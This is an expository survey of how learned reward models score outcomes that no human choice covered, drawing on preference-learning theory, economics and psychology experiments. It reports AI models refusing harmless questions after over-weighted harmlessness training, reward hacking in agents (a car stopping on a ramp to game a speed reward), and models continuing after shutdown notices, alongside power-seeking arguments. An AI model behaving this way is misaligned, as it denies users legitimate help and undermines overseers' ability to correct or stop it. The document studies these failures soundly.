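# Learned Reward Models and Outcomes No Human Choice Has Covered

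## Reward models and the outcomes their data leave out

A reward model is a function that takes in an outcome and returns a number meant to estimate how much people want it. Engineers fit the function to a record of human choices and then use the number to train or steer an AI system. The outcome may be a paragraph of text, a robot's path across a room or a plan for running a power grid. Reward models became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use them to shape language models after the initial training on text. People have only ever chosen among a small part of what could happen, but the function returns a number for any outcome an engineer gives it.

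### From choices to scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. Next, they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

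Fitting requires a rule that ties scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of outcome A. Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores 1 higher than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that people choose A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so a score of 4 can't be interpreted without the alternatives' scores. Lambert points out that adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged.

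To build the function, engineers usually take a language model and attach a small component that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. For each recorded pair, they compute a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If A's score leads B's by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Training lowers the average penalty. If 73 people in 100 pick A, the average is lowest when A's lead is about 1. The fitted lead is the same whether 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or all 100 waver between the two.

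Choice data include ratings as well as comparisons. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in an update to ChatGPT, and *Expanding on Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) later judged that this change may have helped make the chatbot flatter users. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that much other behaviour can also be treated as choice data. They treat an act as a choice from a set of options and assume that the probability of an option rises exponentially with its reward. A demonstration is then a choice of one path from all those the person could have shown. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen the halted path over the one the robot was about to follow. Shoes lined up by a front door are also evidence, since somebody took the trouble to line them up. Nobody observes the options in such cases,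 though, and an engineer who guesses them wrongly may infer the wrong reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same approach to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and shutdowns.

### What no recorded choice covers

An outcome lies outside the data if no recorded choice covers it. Such an outcome may be novel, meaning that it is of a new kind. If a supermarket has never stocked meat grown from cells, its receipts contain no direct evidence of how much customers would want it. An outcome may also be unprecedented, meaning that it is of a familiar kind but has never happened. For example, the people of an island town may have lived through plenty of roadworks, but never the closure of their only bridge. Or an outcome may be extreme, meaning that it is far outside the recorded range, such as a room at 45 degrees when the users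 of a smart thermostat have only rated rooms between 16 and 25.

A reward model still scores all of these by extrapolating from patterns in its data. If most of the thermostat ratings date from winter and favour the warmer room, a straight line fitted to them gives 45 degrees the highest score.

Extrapolation can also work well. The economist Daniel McFadden described one success in Access Magazine in 2002. In the early 1970s, his team forecast how many people would commute on BART, the San Francisco area's new electric railway, before it began running. The team surveyed commuters and fitted a choice model of the same family as the formula above, using details such as travel costs, waiting times and the walk to the stop. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

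The railway was new, but people had been trading off fares, waits and walks for years, so the model only had to recombine them. Even so, McFadden conceded that the team had been partly right for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. The table in Access gives a forecast of 14.9% for buses, against an actual 12.2%, and 55.8% for people driving alone, against 59.9%. These errors happened to have almost no effect on the BART forecast. A forecaster who could check only that figure would have missed the mistake about walking, which would matter a good deal when forecasting use of the next railway.

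*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) argues, from theory and from tests on real preference datasets, that how far a pattern generalizes depends on how well the recorded comparisons connect to the outcomes that need scores. This is a condition on the data, and it assumes that there is something for the data to reveal.

### Three ways to be wrong

Sometimes a reward model misses a preference that people have. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models that researchers had trained with heavy weight on harmlessness, and that refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The reward model used in training gave these refusals good scores, while a second reward model, not used in training, gave them lower scores. The second model was clearly closer to what people want. Such misses are not rare. In *RMGAP*,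 Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could pick the response that suited a particular user's preference, and the best model did so 49.27% of the time.

In other cases, people have no existing preference but would form one if asked, based on whatever the question drew their attention to. Psychologists call this a constructed preference and have produced it in many laboratory experiments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic finding that people choose differently when told "90% survival rate" than when told "10% mortality rate", though the information is identical. A model that predicts such a preference must also predict how the question would be asked.

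Sometimes people have no preference at all. They usually answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers call the result a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who rates the same routine greeting very differently on different occasions. They devised their categories to sort answers people have already given, but the same distinctions apply to answers nobody has given yet, when there are no inconsistent ratings to suggest that a preference is missing.

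The standard method does not allow for this last possibility. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the assumptions on which reward models rest. The first is "Human preferences and goals exist," and the next is that all of them can be quantified and measured. Lambert reports in *The Nature of Preferences* that some behavioural economists reject even the first assumption. In their view, a "preference" may be less a fact about what someone values than a convenient summary of habits, norms, duties and legal constraints.

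The obvious way to fix a bad score for an outcome is to collect more data. Suppose a developer can pay for a million more comparisons involving exactly that outcome.

Collecting more comparisons is worth the money if the model has missed a real preference. Suppose 95 people in 100 would rather have the yogurt question answered, whoever asks them and in whatever words. New comparisons will move the answer's lead over the refusal towards 2.9 and keep it there. But the comparisons have to measure the right thing. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. These annotators have real preferences about different things. More replies to the same vague question will not separate those preferences, but a more specific question might.

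Constructed preferences, by contrast, can change with the wording of the question. Suppose that 80% of people choose A over B under one wording and 40% under another that carries the same information. If the developer uses the two wordings equally often, 60% of the answers favour A, and A's fitted lead is about 0.4. If nine questionnaires in ten use the wording that favours A, the share is 76% and the lead is about 1.15. Collecting more answers would make either estimate more precise but would not show which is right, because the difference between them comes from the developer's choice of wording.

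Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the view that a person's preference is simply the average of their choices over many contexts. They allow that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. They make an exception where the choice varies with surface wording or the order of presentation, and where the annotator never had a preference. Outcomes outside the data raise a further difficulty, because an average needs a population of contexts to average over. Daily life supplies one for bus and car journeys, but somebody has to invent one for an outcome that nobody has faced.

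Where there is no preference, extra data can do harm by making the result look more secure than it is. If people answer at random, the split tends to 50–50 and the fitted lead to zero. The formula also gives a lead of zero when everybody has thought hard and is truly indifferent, or when half the population passionately wants A and the other half B. A system that maximises the score will treat A and B as interchangeable in all of these cases. If people without a view tend to pick whichever option comes first on the screen, the model will learn that habit and score it as if it were a preference.

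### Why the problem grows with capability

The outcomes a weak system can bring about are mostly ones that people know, so a foolish score for a remote outcome does no harm. A thermostat wired to a small heater, for example, can't act on its score for 45 degrees. A more powerful system can produce outcomes that nobody was ever in a position to choose. *Context disaster*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, its best method is to make people happy, and it passes every test. Later it develops molecular engineering, and tiny molecular smiley faces score far higher.

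The limited reach of the data is one problem, and selecting the highest-scoring answer is another. Suppose people would like ten candidate answers equally well, and a reward model's errors on them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top candidate scores about 1.5 higher than a typical one, so the formula predicts that people will choose it 82% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. With a thousand candidates, the lead grows to 3.2 and the prediction to 96%, but the true figure is still 50%. The prediction gets worse because searching more candidates turns up a larger error, even though the reward model is the same.

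In practice, the errors are larger for some outputs than for others, which makes the problem worse. Developers collect feedback on one range of outputs, then optimise a system that produces a different range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a search that uses the reward in regions the preference data barely constrain. In those regions, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. Measurements on trained models confirm the general pattern, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall.

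Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how capability affects what systems do under flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks and trained systems of varying power on them. In one task, a system controlled a car merging onto a busy highway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic, although the real aim was short journeys. Smaller models merged and slowed the other cars a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. As capability increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them the behaviour changed abruptly at some threshold, with little warning. But in an Atari game where the flawed reward favoured staying alive and shooting little, larger models generally did better on the real score too. The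 rewards were hand-written with known flaws, so the experiment is evidence of what optimisation does to an error, but not of how often learned reward models contain one.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this argument for any reward that depends only on outcomes, including one that engineers infer from choice data. A humanoid robot running on a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world into something that scores well, which may look nothing like the world people know. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system will be worse than useless unless its designer supplies an enormous amount of information about what people want. That information must identify enough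 acceptable outcomes for the designer to be sure that the system can reach at least one.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem rests on conditions that are open to dispute. They assume that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, which rules out extrapolation from the start. In a second version, the system generalises perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not at all between them, and they argue that the burden may stay just as large. How far these results apply therefore depends largely on how much a reward model can learn about one kind of outcome from choices about another. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, there is some reward function that, when optimised to some limited degree, is better than having no system at all.

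How far reward models fall short depends on the answers to two questions. The first is what scores they give to novel, unprecedented and extreme outcomes, and how those scores compare with what people say when someone asks them. The second is what an AI system may do on the basis of such a score when the people affected have made no choice. Both questions are harder than they look, because if people form many of their preferences only when asked, it is not obvious what a model is predicting when nobody has asked.

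## Mathematical results: what choices settle about outcomes nobody chose between

Suppose a town has held between 0 and 10 street festivals a year, and an engineer wants a reward model that can score any number of them. Call the number x. The engineer tries two functions on the residents' recorded choices:

Quadratic: r(x) = x − 0.02x²

Logarithmic: r(x) = 15.66 ln(1 + x/15)

Within the recorded range, it hardly matters which function the engineer picks. Both give 0 for no festivals, about 4.5 for five and 8 for ten. Their predictions differ most for the choice between no festivals and one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the quadratic function predicts that 72.7% of residents will choose the festival, and the logarithmic function predicts 73.3%. The engineer would need about 40,000 answers to that question to tell the two functions apart reliably.

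At a hundred festivals a year, the quadratic function gives −100, far worse than having none. The logarithmic function gives about +32, four times the score of the busiest year on record. The quadratic function peaks at 25 festivals, so a planner who trusted it would stop there, while one who trusted the logarithmic function would keep adding more indefinitely. Both shapes are believable, because residents might come to hate the noise or might just care a little less about each extra festival.

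Even if the town collected its 40,000 answers and they favoured the quadratic function, they would not settle the question about a hundred festivals. Some other function matches the quadratic exactly up to ten festivals and differs completely beyond that, and choices among outcomes with 0 to 10 festivals can't show which function is right. The score for a hundred comes from the engineer's assumption, made without the residents, that one formula holds throughout.

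### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how far this problem extends. They model a system that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward at each step. They consider the easiest case for the learner, in which it gets unlimited data from people who choose exactly as it assumes. For each kind of data, they ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged.

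Comparisons determine the reward fairly well. If people compare whole courses of events and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, only two kinds of change to the reward leave their choices unaffected. The first adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving, which never alters which plan is best. The second is more serious, because it can give any value to a step that no possible course of events includes. Nobody ever compares anything that contains such a step. If the town has no way of holding a hundred festivals, for example, the score for a hundred can be anything.

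The result depends on people making mistakes. How often people pick the worse of two options shows how far apart the options' scores are. If everyone always picked the better option, their choices would show the order of the options but not the distances between their scores. A planner needs those distances to weigh a small chance of something terrible against a large chance of something pleasant. The learned distances are therefore only as accurate as the assumed model of people's errors, and Skalse and colleagues point out that under many other kinds of error, choices would not reveal the distances.

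Demonstrations reveal less about rewards than comparisons do. If an expert always acts optimally and never visits a state that was within reach, the reward there can't be high enough to make going there better than what the expert did, but it could be arbitrarily low. For example, the people of an island town could have closed their only bridge at any time and never did. That is some evidence that they don't want it closed, but it doesn't show whether closing it would be a nuisance or a disaster.

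Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the system stays in the environment where it learned, because the rewards that fit the data usually recommend the same plan there. Skalse and colleagues show that those rewards can recommend different plans when the environment changes, even if the change brings no new states. For example, suppose a driver chooses each morning between a main road, which is always worth 3, and a shortcut, which is clear on half of all mornings and jammed on the rest. The driver always takes the shortcut. A clear run might be worth 10 and a jam 0, or they might be worth 6 and 4. The average is 5 either way, so the driver's choices look the same. Then roadworks jam the shortcut every day. The driver should now switch to the main road if a jam is worth 0, but stay on the shortcut if it is worth 4. The driver's earlier choices couldn't show which value was right, though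 asking how much better a clear run is than a jam would have.

Sometimes behaviour narrows the possibilities but leaves more than one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. An observer knows that A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, and that the AI knows this too. Some new patients are also taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper describes two sets of beliefs the AI could hold, both consistent with every observation so far. Under the first, B will work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. Under the second, B will work for 40% and A for 80%, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

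But the observations do limit B's advantage among the new patients to between −40 and +80 percentage points. Without them, it could be anywhere from −100 to +100. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind depend partly on how often the new condition already appeared in the data. When it was common, an observer has a better chance of ruling a choice out. The theorem is about predicting AI systems, but the reasoning applies equally to a person who acts competently on beliefs about cause and effect. It is therefore easier to draw conclusions about an outcome that people have met occasionally than about one they have never met.

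### Preferences or mistakes

All of these results assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, good or bad, that turns rewards into actions. An observer sees only the actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

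A woman's behaviour as she eats lunch fits three descriptions equally well: she wants lunch and is good at getting it, she wants nothing and simply moves as she does, or she wants to go hungry and does exactly the wrong thing at every step.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. A realistic account of human biases needs a long program, while an account in which the person wants nothing and just makes the observed movements is barely longer than a description of those movements. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives an account about as short as the original. They call the argument semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language, but no reasonable language obviously avoids the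 problem. They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply.

This problem is deeper than missing data, because the learner in the theorem is already given what the person would do in every situation, including ones that have never arisen. If the island's bridge closed and half the residents moved to the mainland, an engineer would have the missing observation but still not know whether those residents preferred to leave or had panicked.

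Reward models avoid the theorem by assuming a planner, usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats every error as random. That assumption seems reasonable for a choice between two familiar dinners, but it is much less safe for an outcome that people find frightening or can't picture. Their errors may then all be biased in the same direction, and the fitted function will represent those errors as preferences.

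### Small bets and unlimited prizes

In the festival example, the data didn't settle the extreme case. A strong enough assumption can settle such a case and give the wrong answer. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved a famous result of this kind about a person who refuses a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, which seems sensible. Suppose the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Suppose too, as economists often do, that the person has a utility function over total wealth and chooses the option with the highest average utility. Finally, suppose that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

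Refusing the bet means that the next $110 is worth no more to the person than the last $100, so a dollar of the gain is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as a dollar of the loss. The bet spans $210, and the person refuses it at every level of wealth, so marginal utility (the value of one more dollar) falls by at least 1/11 with every $210 of extra wealth. Someone who became $21,000 richer would value a dollar less than one ten-thousandth as much as before.

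To see what this does to larger bets, let v be the utility of the last $100 the person owns. The first $110 of winnings is worth at most v. At that higher wealth the person would refuse the bet again, so the next $110 is worth no more than the last $100 then in hand, which is at most 10/11 of v. Each further $110 shrinks by the same factor. The most that any prize can be worth is therefore

v × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11v

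Losses grow as wealth falls. The first two losses of $100 cost at least v each, the next two at least 1.1v each, the two after that at least 1.21v each, and so on. Losing $1,000 costs at least

2v × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) = 12.2v

Since 12.2v is more than 11v, the person must refuse to risk $1,000 on the toss of a coin, even for a billion dollars.

Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, but many people refuse the small one. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) offered 77 students in Rotterdam a 50–50 chance to lose €10 or gain €11, and 88% refused. Since people do make these choices and the arithmetic is correct, something must be wrong with the assumed form of the function.

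One reply is that the fault lies in defining utility over total wealth. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) reports that the economists Cox and Sadiraj argued that a utility function over income, meaning gains and losses, avoids the problem. Bleichrodt and colleagues found evidence that supports this view. They offered the students two choices with almost the same odds as before and identical final sums, but described one as risking a loss from money already in hand and the other as a choice between gains. The students refused the gamble 78% of the time when it was described as risking a loss and 62% when it was described as a choice between gains. The difference is modest and the sample small, but a utility function over final wealth predicts no difference. Rabin's calculation depends entirely on the curvature of utility, which had no detectable effect on the students'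 choices.

Changing the rule for averaging over chances may not avoid the paradox. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to a general class of alternatives to expected utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues object that the proof relies on an implausible assumption about how people treat the other risks in their lives. But they agree that the decisive factor is the point from which people measure gains and losses.

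A reward model gives each outcome one score. But if people respond to changes from their current situation, the same outcome needs different scores for different starting points. To score an outcome nobody has experienced, someone also has to guess what people will consider normal by the time it happens.

In climate economics, the expected loss from a catastrophe can depend on a part of the utility function that no human choice has informed. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered catastrophes about which people know too little to put narrow limits on the damage. This uncertainty makes extreme losses more likely than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a small chance of consumption falling to a tenth of its present level, and that each further tenfold fall is half as likely as the one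 before. If utility is −1/c, where c is the fraction of consumption that remains, the losses of utility are 9, 99, 999 and so on. They grow about tenfold at each step while the probabilities only halve, so the expected loss is infinite. If utility is ln c, the losses are 2.3, 4.6, 6.9 and so on, and the expected loss is finite. The two functions nearly coincide for changes of one or two per cent, which are the changes people have experience of choosing between. Weitzman's result that the expected loss can be unlimited is known as the dismal theorem. Nordhaus (2010) agrees that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails where the theorem applies, but says it applies only under limited conditions.

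### How neural networks continue a pattern

A neural network's structure and the way it learns make some continuations beyond the data more likely than others. Fitting one therefore involves assumptions about what happens there, even though engineers don't choose a formula such as a quadratic or a logarithm and the network can take almost any shape within the data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple networks built from ReLUs, standard components that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any line leading away from the origin. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the range of the training data.

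In the festival example, both original functions are rising by about 0.6 per festival at ten festivals. A network that continued at that rate would give a hundred festivals a score of more than 60, higher than either function gives. That score would exceed the one for ten festivals by more than 50. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the network would then predict with near certainty that residents would choose a hundred, even though there is no evidence about choices involving that many.

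Extrapolating in a straight line can also be correct. Xu and colleagues proved that such a network learns a linear pattern perfectly, even far from its training data, if it has enough data and the data extend in every direction. The second condition can easily fail. If every camel in the training photographs is in a desert, the network may extrapolate wrongly to a camel in a meadow, even though it has seen plenty of camels and meadows separately.

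Not every network behaves this way. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer norm, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, keeps the expected output of a very wide network within a fixed bound however far the input is from the data. In the paper's experiments on small networks, the outputs soon levelled off. A network like that might score a hundred festivals not far above 8. Engineers build reward models from modern language models, which contain steps of this kind, so their scores may not continue in a straight line indefinitely. A bounded score may still be wrong, however. The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds, because Ziomek and colleagues show that other settings of such a network can fit the same data and still produce outputs that grow without limit.

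*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found more cautious predictions for images and text. Across eight datasets, as inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved closer to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its constant terms mostly determined the output. A model of ratings that behaved this way would give unfamiliar outcomes roughly the average rating.

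The constant is harder to interpret for a model trained on comparisons. Only differences between scores count, so all constants are equally good blind guesses, and the training objective doesn't determine whether strange outcomes score above or below familiar ones. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which people design to fool a network. A system that searches for the highest score may find such inputs on its own.

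### Are all the fitting functions equally likely?

If many functions fit the data, one option is to treat them as equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, do this for the goals an AI system might learn in training. They illustrate the ambiguity with CoinRun, a video game. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the coin was elsewhere, the trained system ignored it and ran to the end.

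Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns a system in a completely new situation that can either shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it can reach any of n states to which it can keep returning. For any goal on which shutting down is best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those n states produces a new goal. Neither state came up in training, so the new goal fits the training data just as well as the old one. A far-sighted system with the new goal does better by carrying on, because it can collect the swapped reward repeatedly. There are n such swaps, so goals that favour carrying on outnumber goals that favour shutdown by at least n to 1. If training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits, the chance that the system avoids shutdown is at least n/(n+1), or 90% when n is 9. Krakovna and Kramar present the equal chances as a simplifying assumption and call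 for work on how likely it is to hold.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the equal-chances assumption is plainly false. In Thorstad's example, someone comes across another person's pet albino snake, unattended. A decent person who has never been in this situation walks away, however many other things they could do with the snake. On the equal-chances assumption, a goal that favours stealing the snake is as likely as a matching goal that favours walking away, so the chance that an AI system walks away is at most one half and falls as the number of options grows. But AI systems learn to represent things like snakes and theft, and they apply what they have learned to new cases. Thorstad expects a model that would leave a garden snake alone to leave an albino one alone too.

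This objection is convincing for new instances of a familiar kind. The colour of a snake has nothing to do with whether taking it is theft, so a model that has learned about theft shouldn't need to learn it again for each colour. McFadden's forecast for a new railway worked for a similar reason, because fares and waiting times were already familiar. The results on neural networks also count against the assumption that all continuations are equally likely, since training strongly favours some over others.

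The objection is weaker where familiar considerations conflict for the first time. Suppose a reward model has learned two features, respect for property with weight a and the safety of animals with weight b, and that in every recorded comparison one option scored one unit higher on both. The data then determine only the sum of the weights. If people chose the higher-scoring option 88% of the time, a + b is 2, but the weights could be 1 and 1, 1.8 and 0.2, or 0.2 and 1.8.

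In a new case, the albino snake is in a burning pet shop and its owner is nowhere in sight. Leaving the snake respects property but lets the animal die. The lead for leaving it is a − b, so the three pairs of weights predict that 50%, 83% and 17% of people, respectively, would leave it. These predictions differ even though all three models represent theft and fire equally well and score stealing the snake below leaving it on an ordinary day.

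Training will still produce one of them, but not necessarily for a good reason. If both weights start at zero and the engineer uses gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, the weights end up equal. If the engineer records property on a scale with numbers twice as large, the same procedure gives property an effective weight of 1.6 and safety 0.4. This change of units moves the prediction from 50% to 77%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

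Shutdown can involve a conflict like this, between finishing a task and complying with a request to stop. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which the three most capable of thirteen models continued after a shutdown notice in 88% to 95% of runs, though an instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in two of them. Thorstad also accepts that models perform imperfectly outside their training data, and that more training on shutdown requests might help. So the equal-chances assumption does not accurately describe what training does. But the ambiguity that Krakovna and Kramar started from remains wherever the data have never shown how to weigh one consideration against another.

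### What a proof can establish

A proof can show that a guarantee is impossible without a certain assumption, so engineers know which assumption they have to justify. It can also show which data would be useful. For example, a few dozen comparisons in which property and safety conflict would begin to measure the trade-off between them, even if a thousand more without that conflict would not. Where nobody can collect such comparisons, a system can keep several reward functions that fit the existing data and act cautiously when they differ, as in inverse reward design.

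No proof can show that its own assumptions hold for real people. Rabin's calculation showed that an assumption about utility had failed, but it took experiments to find out which one. These theorems also don't show how large the errors of real reward models are, since many theorems prove only that a badly wrong function could fit the data.

Most of them also assume that a true reward function exists. Skalse and colleagues start with one and ask how much of it the data reveal. Residents who have never thought about a hundred festivals may have no view on them, but the mathematics would be the same. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people have such views before anyone asks.

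## Laboratory experiments: how people value something new

Experimenters cannot observe a person's preferences directly to check the person's answers, but they can ask for the same preference in two ways. If the preference already exists, the two answers should agree, just as a balance and a spring scale should agree about which of two parcels is heavier. Economists call this requirement procedure invariance.

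Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed more than two decades of experiments in which people's answers changed with how they were asked about their preferences. Slovic compares three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, like a person who has a fixed preference and reports it with some error. The second calls them as they are, like a person who knows their preferences as surely as the times tables. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," like a person who forms a preference only when asked for one. Slovic concludes that the third view fits the evidence best, at least when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments.

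### Two bets in Las Vegas

One of the best-known tests took place on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In a study published in 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair was:

Safer bet: win 12 chips with probability 11/12, otherwise lose 24

Long shot: win 79 chips with probability 2/12, otherwise lose 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Each gambler chose between them and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The choices split about evenly, but gamblers put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

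A reward model fitted to the choices would give the two bets equal scores. If an engineer instead counted the higher-priced bet as the winner, the model would score the long shot higher by 2, even though the people and the bets are the same.

People who give such answers can lose money. Suppose a gambler prefers a safer bet to a long shot, but values the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter can sell the gambler the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safer bet, which the gambler prefers, and buy that back for 8. The gambler is now 4 chips poorer and holds no bet, and the experimenter can start again. Some people stuck to their answers, and Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that this procedure worked on them.

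Economists were slow to believe in preference reversals. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to address them, but the reversals still appeared. Other economists raised the payoffs or put the money on the desk in front of the participants, and they still found many reversals.

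A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that prices and choices measure different things. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations by adding a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices. For example, the same gambler might be offered 10 chips in place of either bet. If the gambler would rather have 10 chips than the long shot, the price of 12 was too high. If the gambler prefers the long shot to 10 chips, and 10 chips to the safer bet, but still prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the preferences are circular. About 10% of reversals were circular. The rest violated procedure invariance, and overpricing of the long shot was by far the most common cause.

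A failure of procedure invariance can be hard to detect when fitting a reward model. The choices may be consistent with one another, and so may the prices, so an engineer who collects only one kind of answer will see nothing wrong. Circular preferences, by contrast, would show up as contradictions within a set of comparisons.

Slovic's explanation is that a question about money draws attention to amounts of money, so people give the 79 chips more weight when they set a price than when they choose. In one test of this idea, some prizes were cash and others were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% with the cash prizes to 24% with the others.

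### The price of an unpleasant noise

Bets are made of familiar parts. For a less familiar experience, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, used a high-pitched scream played through headphones. They chose it because it had no market price and people could sample it before valuing it.

In the main experiment, 132 people, mostly students at MIT, listened to the scream for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, others said whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest were not asked. Psychologists call a number introduced this way an anchor. Over nine rounds, everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds.

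After each answer, the computer drew a price at random. If it was higher than the participant's price, the participant heard the sound and received the computer's price. If it was lower, the participant got neither the sound nor the money. Participants could not gain by exaggerating, because their stated price decided only whether the deal went ahead, not how much they received.

People who had seen the 10-cent question asked for 39.82 cents on average, and people who had seen the 50-cent question asked for 59.60. The gap did not close over the nine rounds. Because they asked for more, the 50-cent group heard fewer sounds (2.8 on average, against 4.5) and earned less ($1.53, against $2.16).

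Yet prices rose consistently with duration. Across all participants, the average was 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 cents for thirty and 66 cents for sixty, and the ratios between these prices were about the same whichever anchor people had seen. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary price levels and stable ratios coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, and that almost any cue can determine where in that range their first answer falls. In their account, people then remember that answer and keep later ones consistent with it.

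Several follow-up experiments tested whether the pattern would hold under other conditions. One used sounds ten times as long and ten times as much money, with the first three digits of each participant's social security number as the anchor. Participants with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and those with high numbers asked for $5.76. Another took people through three different sounds with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the last sound everybody had seen all three anchors, but those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started with 90 asked for 63. A third experiment used no money. People chose between listening to the sound and drinking vinegar mixed with Gatorade. The longest sound they would accept to avoid the drink averaged 82 seconds among those first asked about one minute and 162 seconds among those first asked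 about three.

After the experiment with social security numbers, participants ranked five minutes of the sound among everyday nuisances such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. Their anchors did not affect this ranking. Participants seem to have known roughly how annoying the sound was, but not what that was worth in dollars.

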